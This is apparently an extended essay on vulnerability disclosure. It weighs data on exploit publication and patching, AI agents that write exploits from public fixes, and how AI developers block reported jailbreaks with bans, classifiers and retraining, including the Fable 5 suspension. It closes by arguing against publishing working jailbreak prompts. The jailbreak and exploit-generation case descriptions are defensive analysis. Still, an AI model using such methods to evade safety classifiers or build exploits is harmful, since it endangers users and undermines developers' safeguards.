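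In these data, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code preceded the patch. This figure grew from 47 days partly because the analysts followed the flaws for longer, and the gap widens over time. To test the first hypothesis, they compared how quickly customers fixed the two kinds of flaw in the year after publication. When the exploit came first, customers took a mean of 63 days to fix a flaw, and 112 days to fix half of the vulnerable machines. When the patch came first, they took 53 and 97 days. The analysts therefore rejected the hypothesis.

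The analysts also rejected a second hypothesis, that attackers had been active all along and were merely revealed by new signatures, the patterns security products use to recognise attacks. If that were true, detections should surge on the day a signature comes out. Someone did detect an attack that day for 17% of flaws, but fewer than 0.2% of all detections happened then, and most of the activity came over the following months. Signatures also tended to appear sooner when the patch preceded the exploit.

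Among flaws that attackers had used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. The analysts concluded that releasing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders, and they suspected that releasing them at any time might do the same.

### What the comparisons leave open

Some of the 98 days comes from counting the delay from the release of the patch. Suppose attackers always need 30 days to start using a published exploit. If somebody publishes the exploit 60 days before the patch, attacks begin 30 days before the patch. If somebody publishes it 30 days after the patch, attacks begin 60 days after it. The attackers worked at the same speed both times, so the 90-day difference comes entirely from when the exploit was published relative to the patch. Early release still harms customers here,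 because they face attacks with no patch available.

The comparison of 63 days with 53 has a similar problem. The count started when the CVE record came out, even if customers had no patch to install yet. If patches took longer to arrive in the group where the exploit came first, some of the extra ten days may be time spent waiting for the vendor. The figures provide no evidence that early exploits speed up installation, but they aren't enough to establish a slowdown.

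More importantly for Metasploit, both groups had exploit code. The analysts compared code that came out before the patch with code that came out after it. They didn't compare how quickly customers patched flaws whose exploit code came out after the patch with how quickly they patched flaws that had none. Most Metasploit modules come out after the patch, as the BlueKeep module did, so the main test in volume 7 doesn't measure the effect of Rapid7's usual practice. Volume 7 also counts everything from a rough proof of concept to a finished weapon as exploit code, and it gives no separate result for packaged modules.

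The 15-fold difference is between flaws with public exploit code and flaws without it, but these are different kinds of flaw. People write exploits for flaws that are worth exploiting, and attackers choose their targets for the same reason. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that exploit code is much more likely to appear for some types of weakness than for others, and slightly more likely for severe flaws. The Cyentia Institute tried to make the comparison fairer by looking only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the difference rose to nearly 30 times. The original difference therefore didn't arise simply because the flaws with public code included more of this dangerous type, but the narrower comparison still doesn't account for how popular the product was or how easy each flaw was to exploit.

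Volume 6 reports that a lot of exploit code comes out around the day of the patch, and suggests this is probably because everyone realised at once that the flaw was important. The same realisation could bring in attackers, with or without public code. Attacks can also lead to public exploit code, since a researcher may write an exploit after seeing somebody use one. Attacks came before public exploit code for 21.1% of the flaws in volume 6. Volume 7 claims to have ruled out all other explanations, but it tested only two.

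Kenna's sponsorship seems a smaller worry. The company benefits from the finding that attackers use very few flaws, because customers then need help identifying those flaws, but it has no obvious commercial reason to want early exploits to look harmful.

The recorded dates of attacks can be wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to work out from public records how long attackers had used each flaw before a patch appeared. In their first attempt, 40% of the first-attack dates were really the dates on which someone had published an exploit, because one of the programs that collected the data had put them in the wrong category. When they corrected this, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. A study with this mistake would find, almost by definition, that exploit code leads to attacks. The Cyentia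 Institute defines the two events separately, and there is no sign that it made the same mistake, but its readers can't check because the data belong to Kenna and its partners.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found a dated patch for only 15.7% of the 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. Most of the attack dates were the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the attacks began. Anyone who gives a precise number of days between exploit, patch and attack should be able to say where each date came from.

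Even with these caveats, the case against releasing an exploit before the patch is still strong. Early release gives attackers a period when most customers can do little to protect themselves, and customers don't seem to fix the flaw any faster afterwards. There is much less evidence on releasing an exploit after the patch.

### How much time customers need

When exploit code is published, it usually appears quickly. Householder and colleagues studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. The median delay was two days, but the mean was 91, because a few exploits came out very late. Customers take much longer than two days to patch. In volume 6, organisations took about a month after the patch to fix half of their vulnerable machines and about five months to fix 80%. Attackers had already been detected exploiting about 44% of the flaws by the end of that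 first month.

For this reason, the Cyentia Institute asked researchers to leave more time between patch and exploit. In volume 7, it praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for giving customers 30 more days to patch before it publishes full details. On the figures above, 30 days would let customers fix about half of their machines before the exploit came out, but would do little for the slowest fifth, who would still be vulnerable after five months.

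How quickly software gets patched depends far more on the product than on when an exploit is published. According to the Cyentia Institute, organisations fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took around 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP. That gap of more than two years is far larger than the ten-day difference between 53 and 63 days. Cyentia attributes the faster patching partly to automatic updates. Vendors can probably get more patches installed by making updates automatic than researchers can by publishing exploits.

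### Testing and detection

Rapid7 and others who publish exploits can reply that these studies measure the wrong thing. An exploit lets an organisation check whether a flaw affects it and whether the patch worked. Tran and colleagues found that 70.2% of the patches in their sample contained no test files, so a customer often has no ready-made way to check. Some organisations will run the exploit and find that their setup protects them. They can sensibly delay the patch, but they will look like slow patchers in Kenna's data.

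Testing can also inflate the figures for attacks. The Cyentia Institute acknowledged that some of the activity in its data came from security teams testing their own organisations' defences. These teams use public exploit code because it is easy to get, so some of the 15-fold difference may come from the defensive testing that Rapid7 wants to encourage. Nobody has worked out how much, but testing would have to account for a great deal of the activity to explain the whole difference.

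Detection is a better reply, because an organisation can often add a detection rule to its network long before it dares to update a critical server. For *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) ran about 300 cloud servers at a time, constantly changing their addresses, and recorded the traffic that strangers sent to them over two years. They saw attacks on 63 newly published flaws. Judged only by whether events happened in the right order, such as a fix before an attack, coordinated disclosure succeeded 56% of the time. But when they counted individual attacks, detection rules available at the time would have stopped 95% of the traffic, because all but a few attacks came after the relevant rule existed.

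The 95% figure is optimistic because it assumes that organisations install each new rule automatically, as soon as it comes out. Pauley and colleagues also used detection rules to identify the attacks, so any attack that no rule recognised would be missing from the total. Even so, an unpatched machine isn't necessarily defenceless, and a study of patching will miss much of what defenders do.

Detection may not require a *public* exploit. Pauley and colleagues recommend including the makers of detection products in coordinated disclosure, so that rules can come out with the announcement or before it. Those companies could receive the exploit in private. This fits the Cyentia Institute's finding that signatures appeared sooner when the patch came first, which its analysts attributed to better coordination. The arrangement would leave out defenders who write their own rules or depend on free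 tools, the people Rapid7 says it has in mind. A public module may be the only exploit they get. The strongest case for Metasploit is therefore that it lets defenders test their own defences when they could not otherwise afford to, which has little to do with the speed of patching.

### When AI can write the exploit

The older studies all come from a time when turning a patch into an exploit took an expert. Tran and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to write a proof of concept from only the patch and the surrounding public code. They tested it on known flaws in JavaScript packages. Its best version succeeded for 85.3% of them, and the average cost per flaw never exceeded 25 cents. Most of the progress came from the underlying model. When they simply prompted the models, without any of their improvements, GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, succeeded for 19.5% of the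 flaws, while the recent Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded for 77.9%.

These were mostly small packages, and a proof of concept is far from a finished exploit. Shehada and Qian (2026) gave AI agents a much harder task in *Aftershock*. Android phones run a version of Linux, whose developers publish their fixes, often months before the fixes reach phones. Shehada and Qian gave the agents these public fixes and asked them to write exploits that would let an ordinary app take complete control of the phone. They used models that anyone can buy access to, and blocked web searches so that the agents could not copy existing exploits.

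Of 152 candidate flaws, the agents managed to trigger 38 from an ordinary app and produced working exploits for 17. The median successful case took 14.3 hours of the agent's time and $321 in fees. The exploits were also fairly dependable, with a median success rate of 90% on repeated runs, and 12 of 14 trials on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones succeeded. (The $321 leaves out money spent on the flaws that defeated the agents, so an attacker who tried them all would pay more for each exploit.)

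The two studies weaken the argument for holding back exploit code once a fix is public, at least for open-source software. The delay JetBrains wanted between a patch and the full details is less useful if an attacker can buy those details for a few hundred dollars. It may still help with closed-source products, where the attacker has to compare two versions of a finished program, but neither study tested that.

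A published module still saves work for people who can't or won't do this themselves, because somebody has already tested it. Without one, an attacker with little skill would have to find a model that will write the exploit, then judge whether the exploit works. Mosk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict risky cyber uses in the public versions of their models and reserve less restricted versions for vetted professionals. The coin miners who waited for Metasploit's BlueKeep module would probably have an easier time today, but using a free module would still be easier than getting an AI to write an exploit.

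The benefit to defenders shrinks for the same reason. If a proof of concept costs a few cents, an administrator who wants to check a patch doesn't have to wait for Metasploit. Metasploit's vetting is still valuable, since few administrators would want to test a server their company depends on with an exploit that a model had just written. Careful defenders may need that vetting more than attackers do, because an attacker who crashes a stranger's machine can often just try the next one.

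Some early evidence also shows what happens when exploit code becomes more plentiful. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding flaws than any available to the public. Mosk compared the vulnerabilities these organisations disclosed before and after the launch with those disclosed by two other groups, Chinese firms that could not use the model and 26 other large firms that did not have it at first. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures. Relative to the other large firms, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, but the number that attackers used within three months did not detectably change.

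Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that offer the best return. This would explain the pattern, which doesn't fit the idea that attackers use whatever code they are given. But attacks are so rare in these data that he can rule out only large effects, such as a doubling. If attacks had risen by two-thirds along with the exploit code, he might well have missed it. His data also end in October 2026, only about half a year after the launch.

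Despite the extra work, the vendors in Mosk's study fixed flaws reported from outside about as quickly as before, and he can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, still took a median of one day to pass on a fix. Mosk could not see when users installed these patches. He also warns that fixing may become a bottleneck, because the firms had found far more flaws than they had disclosed.

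The delay is much longer on phones. Shehada and Qian traced the fixes for the flaws that their agents had exploited. In the eight cases where a fix reached a Pixel 9 or Pixel 10 during the study, it arrived a median of 181 days after the original Linux fix. Some fixes had not arrived by the end of the study, so the true delay is probably longer. Of the official software releases for these phones, 64.1% came out with at least one of the flaws after its CVE record was already public.

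A published exploit can't make the owner of such a phone install a patch sooner, because there is no patch to install. It might put pressure on Google, but Google may not always know which of the many Linux fixes matter for Android. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins. Android's maintainers could run the same kind of system themselves to learn which fixes are urgent, as Shehada and Qian point out, and they wouldn't have to publish any exploits to do so.

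## Can an AI developer fix a reported jailbreak without retraining the model?

Most chatbots are hosted models, which run on their developer's servers, so the developer can change them for every user at once. The owner of an Android phone, by contrast, may wait six months for a fix that Linux's developers have already published.

A programmer can often repair a buffer overflow by correcting a few lines of code. A language model's behaviour, however, depends on billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its developer usually can't identify the few that make a jailbreak work. People therefore tend to assume that the only remedy is to retrain the model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining the largest models is so slow and expensive that their safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

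A developer can block a reported jailbreak without retraining the model by stopping the prompt from reaching it, stopping the answer from reaching the user, or shutting out the user. The model stays as vulnerable as it was, but an attacker can't exploit that while the block works. If retraining were the only remedy, anyone who reported a jailbreak would have to keep it secret for months or accept that people would use it in the meantime.

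The table lists the main fixes, roughly from fastest to slowest. Developers rarely say how long a fix took, so the times are estimates.

| Fix | What it stops | How soon | Cost to legitimate users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account bans and monitoring | One user, until that user opens another account | Minutes to days after someone notices | Mistaken bans, and longer storage of private conversations |
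| Simple input and output filters | Prompts or answers that closely resemble known ones | Hours | Some refusals of harmless requests |
| Retrained safety classifier | The reported technique and many of its variants | Hours to weeks | Refusals of harmless requests, especially if the developer is in a hurry |
| Further training of the model | The model's own willingness to answer | A day in one proposal, but often months | Possibly a more cautious model on unrelated topics |
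| New model | Many known jailbreaks at once | Months | Products built on the old model may behave differently |

### Banning the user

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how an imaginary developer might argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. If a user repeatedly makes suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a member of staff reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also checks users' identities, because otherwise a banned user could open another account.

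Banning an account doesn't stop other people from using the same prompt. Bans work best against attackers who need many attempts. If a jailbreak works one time in twenty, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty tries, but only a 23% chance if the developer closes the account after five.

Monitoring can also catch a jailbreak that got past every other safeguard, though only after the user has read the answer. That may be soon enough if the user needs weeks of help to do any damage, but not if a single answer is dangerous. Monitoring also requires developers to keep records. Anthropic requires customer data for its Claude Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this hurts its relations with customers.

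### Learning from one example

Developers can fix some jailbreaks with an ordinary software repair, without even improving the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that developers testing a system of safety classifiers found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks. A misconfigured classifier may not block anything.

When the filter itself misses an attack, the developer has to teach it to recognise similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this could work. They had seen researchers break new defences within hours of release, so they proposed that developers stop trying to build a perfect defence in advance and get better at noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

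Their benchmark contained six kinds of jailbreak and three models, GPT-4o and two much smaller open-weight models. Each model had an input guard, a classifier that judged the user's message before the model could answer it. The defender saw a few successful examples of each kind of attack, or in the hardest case only one. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at a range of harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation". They used the imitations in five defences:

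- automatically written text patterns, which block any prompt that matches them
- a simple statistical classifier that works on a numerical summary of the prompt
- similar known attacks, shown to the guard as examples each time it judges a prompt
- extra text, added to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack
- further training of the guard itself

None of these involved retraining the main model. The text patterns, the examples and the extra text required no training at all. After one example of each attack, the text patterns cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold. But they did considerably worse on variants, which are reworked versions of an attack that get past the fix for the original.

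Further training of the guard worked best. With one example of each attack, it reduced successful attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and successful variants by 93.6%. Across both groups, the retrained guard let through about 1.3% of attacks when its training included 1,000 imitations of each kind, compared with 12% when it included none.

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Peng and colleagues ran the defended models on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT from which they had filtered inappropriate material. All five defences made the models refuse more of these harmless requests. Retraining the guard caused the smallest increase, but the test somewhat favoured it. The retrained guard had been trained on WildChat requests and the original guard probably hadn't, so some of the retrained guard's accuracy may have come from training on similar requests.

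The study tested models that are now old and attacks that researchers already knew about. Its most useful finding for disclosure is probably that one working example was enough. A developer can make many imitations of a prompt that somebody sends it privately, but it needs the prompt itself, which a bare notice or a redacted transcript doesn't include.

### Why the fix wears off

A software patch usually keeps working for as long as it stays installed, but a jailbreak classifier gets worse over time because people stop using the attacks it learned and invent others. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model to tell the two apart, using only the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

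They then retrained the detector every week on that week's messages, using the detector's own labels because having people label every message would be far too expensive. This worked as well as retraining on correct labels, although it could have reinforced the detector's mistakes. Averaged over the period, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the one trained only on the first month.

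Both figures come from a setting at which the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Even at this low rate, a popular service that handled ten million harmless messages a day would block 10,000 of them.

The method needs enough correctly labelled data at the start. When Piet and colleagues gave the detector a week of such data instead of a month, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even though they allowed it three times as many false alarms. With correct labels every week, it would have missed 0.2%.

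It also relies on attacks changing slowly, and they may change faster in practice than in the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from just 76 texts on a website where people shared and voted on them. Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate which texts people were using each day, and attached different harmful requests to them. The detector therefore received many of the same texts repeatedly. Attackers in 2026 who use AI to write new jailbreaks may repeat themselves less.

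Piet and colleagues also tested two kinds of automatically generated attack that were missing from the training data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the weekly detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

For such attacks they built a separate monitor, which uses the division between exploit and payload. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind of attack and 79% of the other. The monitor is less accurate than the weekly detector on familiar attacks, and it acts only after the model has answered. But it can find the first examples of a new attack, which the developer can use to retrain the classifier.

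### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of a major commercial model, and the developer's remedy was a new classifier.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, because the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than almost any human expert. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only low-risk material.

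Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June with a report on how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, without giving details of the threat.

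The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

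People disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including a rival's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

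Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but an outside expert broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said that the researchers had tested the technique only on known flaws and on flaws they had planted in code themselves. But she confirmed that they were trying to get past the safeguards, and that someone could develop the output into proof-of-concept code in several stages.

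A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated. The source believed the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The dispute was partly about how quickly a developer should respond to a jailbreak that it considers minor.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

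The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, but training it probably took less than 19 days, since some of that time presumably went on outside testing and negotiation.

Anthropic does not mention retraining the underlying model. If its account is complete, it fixed a reported jailbreak in under three weeks by replacing a much smaller system that runs alongside the model, and the fix satisfied the government that had just forced it to withdraw the product. The case is less helpful for judging how well such fixes work, because the 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants.

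The quick fix inconvenienced legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A developer in a hurry can make a classifier block a whole area of work, then take longer to train it to recognize the safe requests in that area.

Anthropic had done the same with biology. It launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the slower work that followed. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The update came out on 7 August, about two months after the launch, but Fable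 still would not help with professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

### Changing the model itself

A classifier can block a jailbreak without changing how the model responds to it, so a developer may want to train the model as well, which doesn't have to mean retraining it from scratch. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tests a small set of extra parameters that a developer can train with little compute and attach to an existing model. In tests on three open-weight models, three jailbreak methods succeeded every time, even with a safety instruction added to the prompt. None succeeded when the extra parameters were attached.

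The result is encouraging, but every success rate was either 100% or 0%, which is suspiciously clean. This suggests that the attacks were easy to tell apart from other requests once the model had learned their distinguishing features. The models were also far smaller than the ones governments worry about.

Clymer and colleagues propose a much faster routine for a hosted model. Their hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks from its own output classifiers, the internet, and a bounty programme that pays for reports. It also buys them on the black market if the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay. It adds the jailbreaks to the training data for both the classifiers and the assistant, and updates all of these models every 24 hours.

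Clymer and colleagues propose this but don't claim that any developer does it. Updating a large assistant every day would be a big change from the delay of months that Piet and colleagues describe. Each update could also change how the assistant behaves on unrelated tasks, so it would need testing before release. Updating only the classifiers every day seems much more realistic. The smallest classifiers are linear probes, which read a model's internal activity as it works, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that training them is extremely efficient.

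Clymer and colleagues also plan for jailbreaks that the daily updates can't handle. If tests suggest that risk will pass the acceptable limit, the developer has one month to improve its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. They chose a month arbitrarily, then simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example numbers, risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers needed time to turn the assistant's answers into real harm. They accept that a month would be far too long if an attacker could do serious damage within days.

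The slowest remedy is a new model. In June, Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of the jailbreaks catalogued by the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short. The drop can't be credited to better training alone, because Fable 5 also had much broader classifiers.

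### Variants

Attackers only occasionally get around a software patch, because a good patch removes the bug and rewriting the exploit won't bring it back. They can usually get around a fix for a jailbreak, because the model can still produce the answer and they only need another way to ask for it.

Peng and colleagues' best defence let through about 6.4% of the variants that had worked before. If an attacker had 20 such variants, each with an independent 6.4% chance of surviving the fix, the chance that at least one survived would be about 73% (1 − 0.936²⁰). The true figure may be a good deal lower, because a classifier that recognises one variant will probably recognise similar ones. But an attacker can also see what the classifier blocks and adjust the next attempt. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may design attacks around it. Piet and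 colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

How well a fix blocks other attacks depends heavily on how much they differ from the one it was made for. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing guards could block as few as 12% of attacks from jailbreak methods missing from their training. The paper's proposed system detects prompts that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It needed a median of two updates to block every attack in the test.

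*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that AdaptiveGuard can't learn from some new threats because they look like ordinary messages and it never detects them. The paper's own guardrail, which its developers retrained on real traffic as new threats appeared, scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on three published jailbreak methods it had never trained on. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn more than the wording of the prompts it has seen, but the test was probably easier than facing someone who keeps reworking a prompt until it beats that particular guardrail.

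Developers can make successful variants rare and time-consuming to find. In one experiment, Anthropic added prototype classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on the market, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions didn't count, so the experiment provides little evidence about narrower attacks like the one Amazon reported.

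Nobody has made a model that resists every attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, although this was becoming much harder. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance, and its draft scale for jailbreak severity allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. If the only way to block an attack is to block something that most users need, a new classifier won't solve the problem. The developer then has to tolerate the jailbreak, frustrate its customers by blocking what they need, or wait for a better model.

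### Open-weight copies

All of this assumes the developer controls the computers that run the model. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download. Its developer can't ban users, because there are no accounts, or put a classifier in front of a copy on somebody else's machine. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their argument, which relies on the developer being able to restrict access if everything else fails. Anthropic withdrew Fable from all users in one evening, which nobody could do with a model that people had already downloaded.

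The developer can still publish something for people to install, such as a corrected version of the model, a safety classifier to run beside it, or a small add-on like the one in *Patching LLM Like Software*. The owner of an unpatched server is usually the victim of an exploit and so has good reason to install a patch. With a downloaded model, the person who has to install the patch may be the attacker, who has no reason to make the model refuse and can keep the old files indefinitely. The attacker may not even need a jailbreak, since anyone with the files can train the model to stop refusing.

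A prompt may also work on both hosted and open-weight models. 0DIN's catalogue lists one jailbreak that affects hosted models from Anthropic and Google as well as Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1, whose files are public. Anthropic and Google could each block it on their own servers, but it would still work on downloaded copies of Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1. 0DIN rates this jailbreak's severity as low, but a more dangerous prompt could affect a similar range of models.

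Some people who run open-weight models do want the fix. For example, a bank that deploys a customer-service chatbot built on Llama wants to stop its users from jailbreaking it. The bank can add a classifier or install a corrected model as soon as one is available. Much like a company with an unpatched TeamCity server, the bank has to be told about the flaw and remains exposed until its own staff make the change.

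## Would publishing a working jailbreak prompt prevent more harm than it causes?

Rapid7 based its arguments for publishing exploits on products that customers run themselves. Every customer has to install the patch, check that it worked and watch for attacks in the meantime, and a Metasploit module can help with that. The developer of a hosted model does this work centrally and can start once it receives the prompt privately. Most of Rapid7's reasons are therefore much weaker for jailbreaks, although the argument that publication puts pressure on developers still has some force when a developer ignores private reports.

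### Pressure on the developer

There is fairly good evidence that software vendors patch a flaw sooner when it is disclosed, but not that they need a public exploit to do so. Security companies tend to rely on their own impressions for the second claim. Trustwave wrote in its disclosure policy, now on LevelBlue's website, that many vulnerabilities go unnoticed until somebody adds proof-of-concept code, after which "the patches seem to magically flow".

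An AI developer can come under a lot of pressure even if nobody publishes a prompt. Amazon took its Fable 5 jailbreak to US officials, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model for 19 days. But few people who find jailbreaks can reach US officials, and some can't even get a reply from the developer.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports one researcher's complaint. In July he and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock-market launch he tried one again, and Claude fell for exactly the same prompts. He says Anthropic has not answered his reports about it. This is only his account, and he may have reached a different version of Claude from the one Anthropic fixed. But blocking an exact prompt is about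 the easiest fix there is, so if he is right, the company has little excuse.

In software, a finder in this position would usually feel free to publish. VulnCheck warns vendors that its coordinated timeline may no longer apply if they say they won't fix a flaw, and Rapid7 may publish details of a hosted flaw that is still open after 60 days. Publishing seems fair for jailbreaks too, but the finder still has to decide what to include. The news that Anthropic had closed a case while the same prompts still worked would embarrass the company even without the prompts. Including them would add pressure mainly by increasing the danger, mostly to people outside the company.

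### Customers with nothing to install

Rapid7 also wants customers to hear about exploits so that they patch quickly. A chatbot's users have no patch to install, and Rapid7's policy on hosted flaws takes this into account. The case for alerting users is even weaker for jailbreaks, because the user who types one in is the attacker.

The best justification for Metasploit is that it lets people test their own defences, but this only applies to people who have defences to test. A jailbreak for an AI developer's own chatbot is much like the Facebook attacks that Metasploit's developers reject. The comparison is weaker when other companies build products on the model and add their own filters. Those companies have good reason to test their filters and may need working attacks to do so, although the AI developer or a testing company could supply these privately.

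### Building detections

Peng and colleagues found that one working example can be enough to train a guard against similar prompts, so a private report gives the developer nearly everything it needs. Publication mostly benefits other defenders, such as developers whose models fall for the same prompt and companies that sell safety classifiers. The finder may not know all of them, and publishing reaches them all at once, but it also reaches attackers the same day.

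Security professionals have had much the same argument about prompt injections. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler (2025) asks whether published injection prompts are more like Metasploit modules or zero-days (exploits for flaws with no patch). He was replying to Disesdi Susanna Cox, who thinks publishing successful prompts makes things considerably worse. Cox argues that no security fix exists, and that a system hardened against even 50,000 prompts remains open to an almost infinite number of variants. Miessler answers that a defence that stops 50% to 90% of attacks is still worth having, and that defenders need to know how attacks work to build one.

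Miessler is right that partial defences are valuable, but a finder can help defenders build them by sending the prompt privately. He also says that he and his friends in the business don't publish prompts that worked against customers, though they might share the technique or its category. His claim that publishing offensive tools has helped defenders more than attackers relies on research he had an AI system do. He describes the results as mixed, and the studies of exploit code and patching are less encouraging.

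### Proof

A working exploit also proves that the finder isn't exaggerating, which outsiders have trouble judging from a description. When Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, most people had no way to tell who was right. But a developer can test a prompt it receives privately, and an independent expert can then confirm the result for everyone else, as Katie Moussouris partly did in that case.

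A published jailbreak doesn't remain good proof for long. Anyone who doubts an old software exploit can install the vulnerable version and test it, but outsiders can't return to a hosted model's old safeguards after the developer changes them. If the model then refuses the prompt, a reader can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the finder made it up. Publishing the prompt before the fix makes it most convincing, but is also most dangerous.

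### Reproducible research

Some jailbreak researchers withhold details that scientists normally publish so that others can repeat their work. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reworked 264 test prompts covering 11 kinds of hazard using known jailbreaks, then tried both versions on eight open-weight models. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Maple and colleagues published these results but withheld the attack prompts, templates and code, and they reserve the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They wanted to limit the risk of misuse and to prevent overfitting, where a model resists a benchmark's particular attacks but is no better at resisting others.

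*ADVERSA* (2026) similarly withholds prompts that succeeded in tests on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because the exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Other researchers can ask the author for the prompts. The author also didn't notify the three companies, reasoning that the general strategies were already well known. This seems a mistake, because a developer can use the exact wording to train its classifiers, and sending it privately would have taken very little effort.

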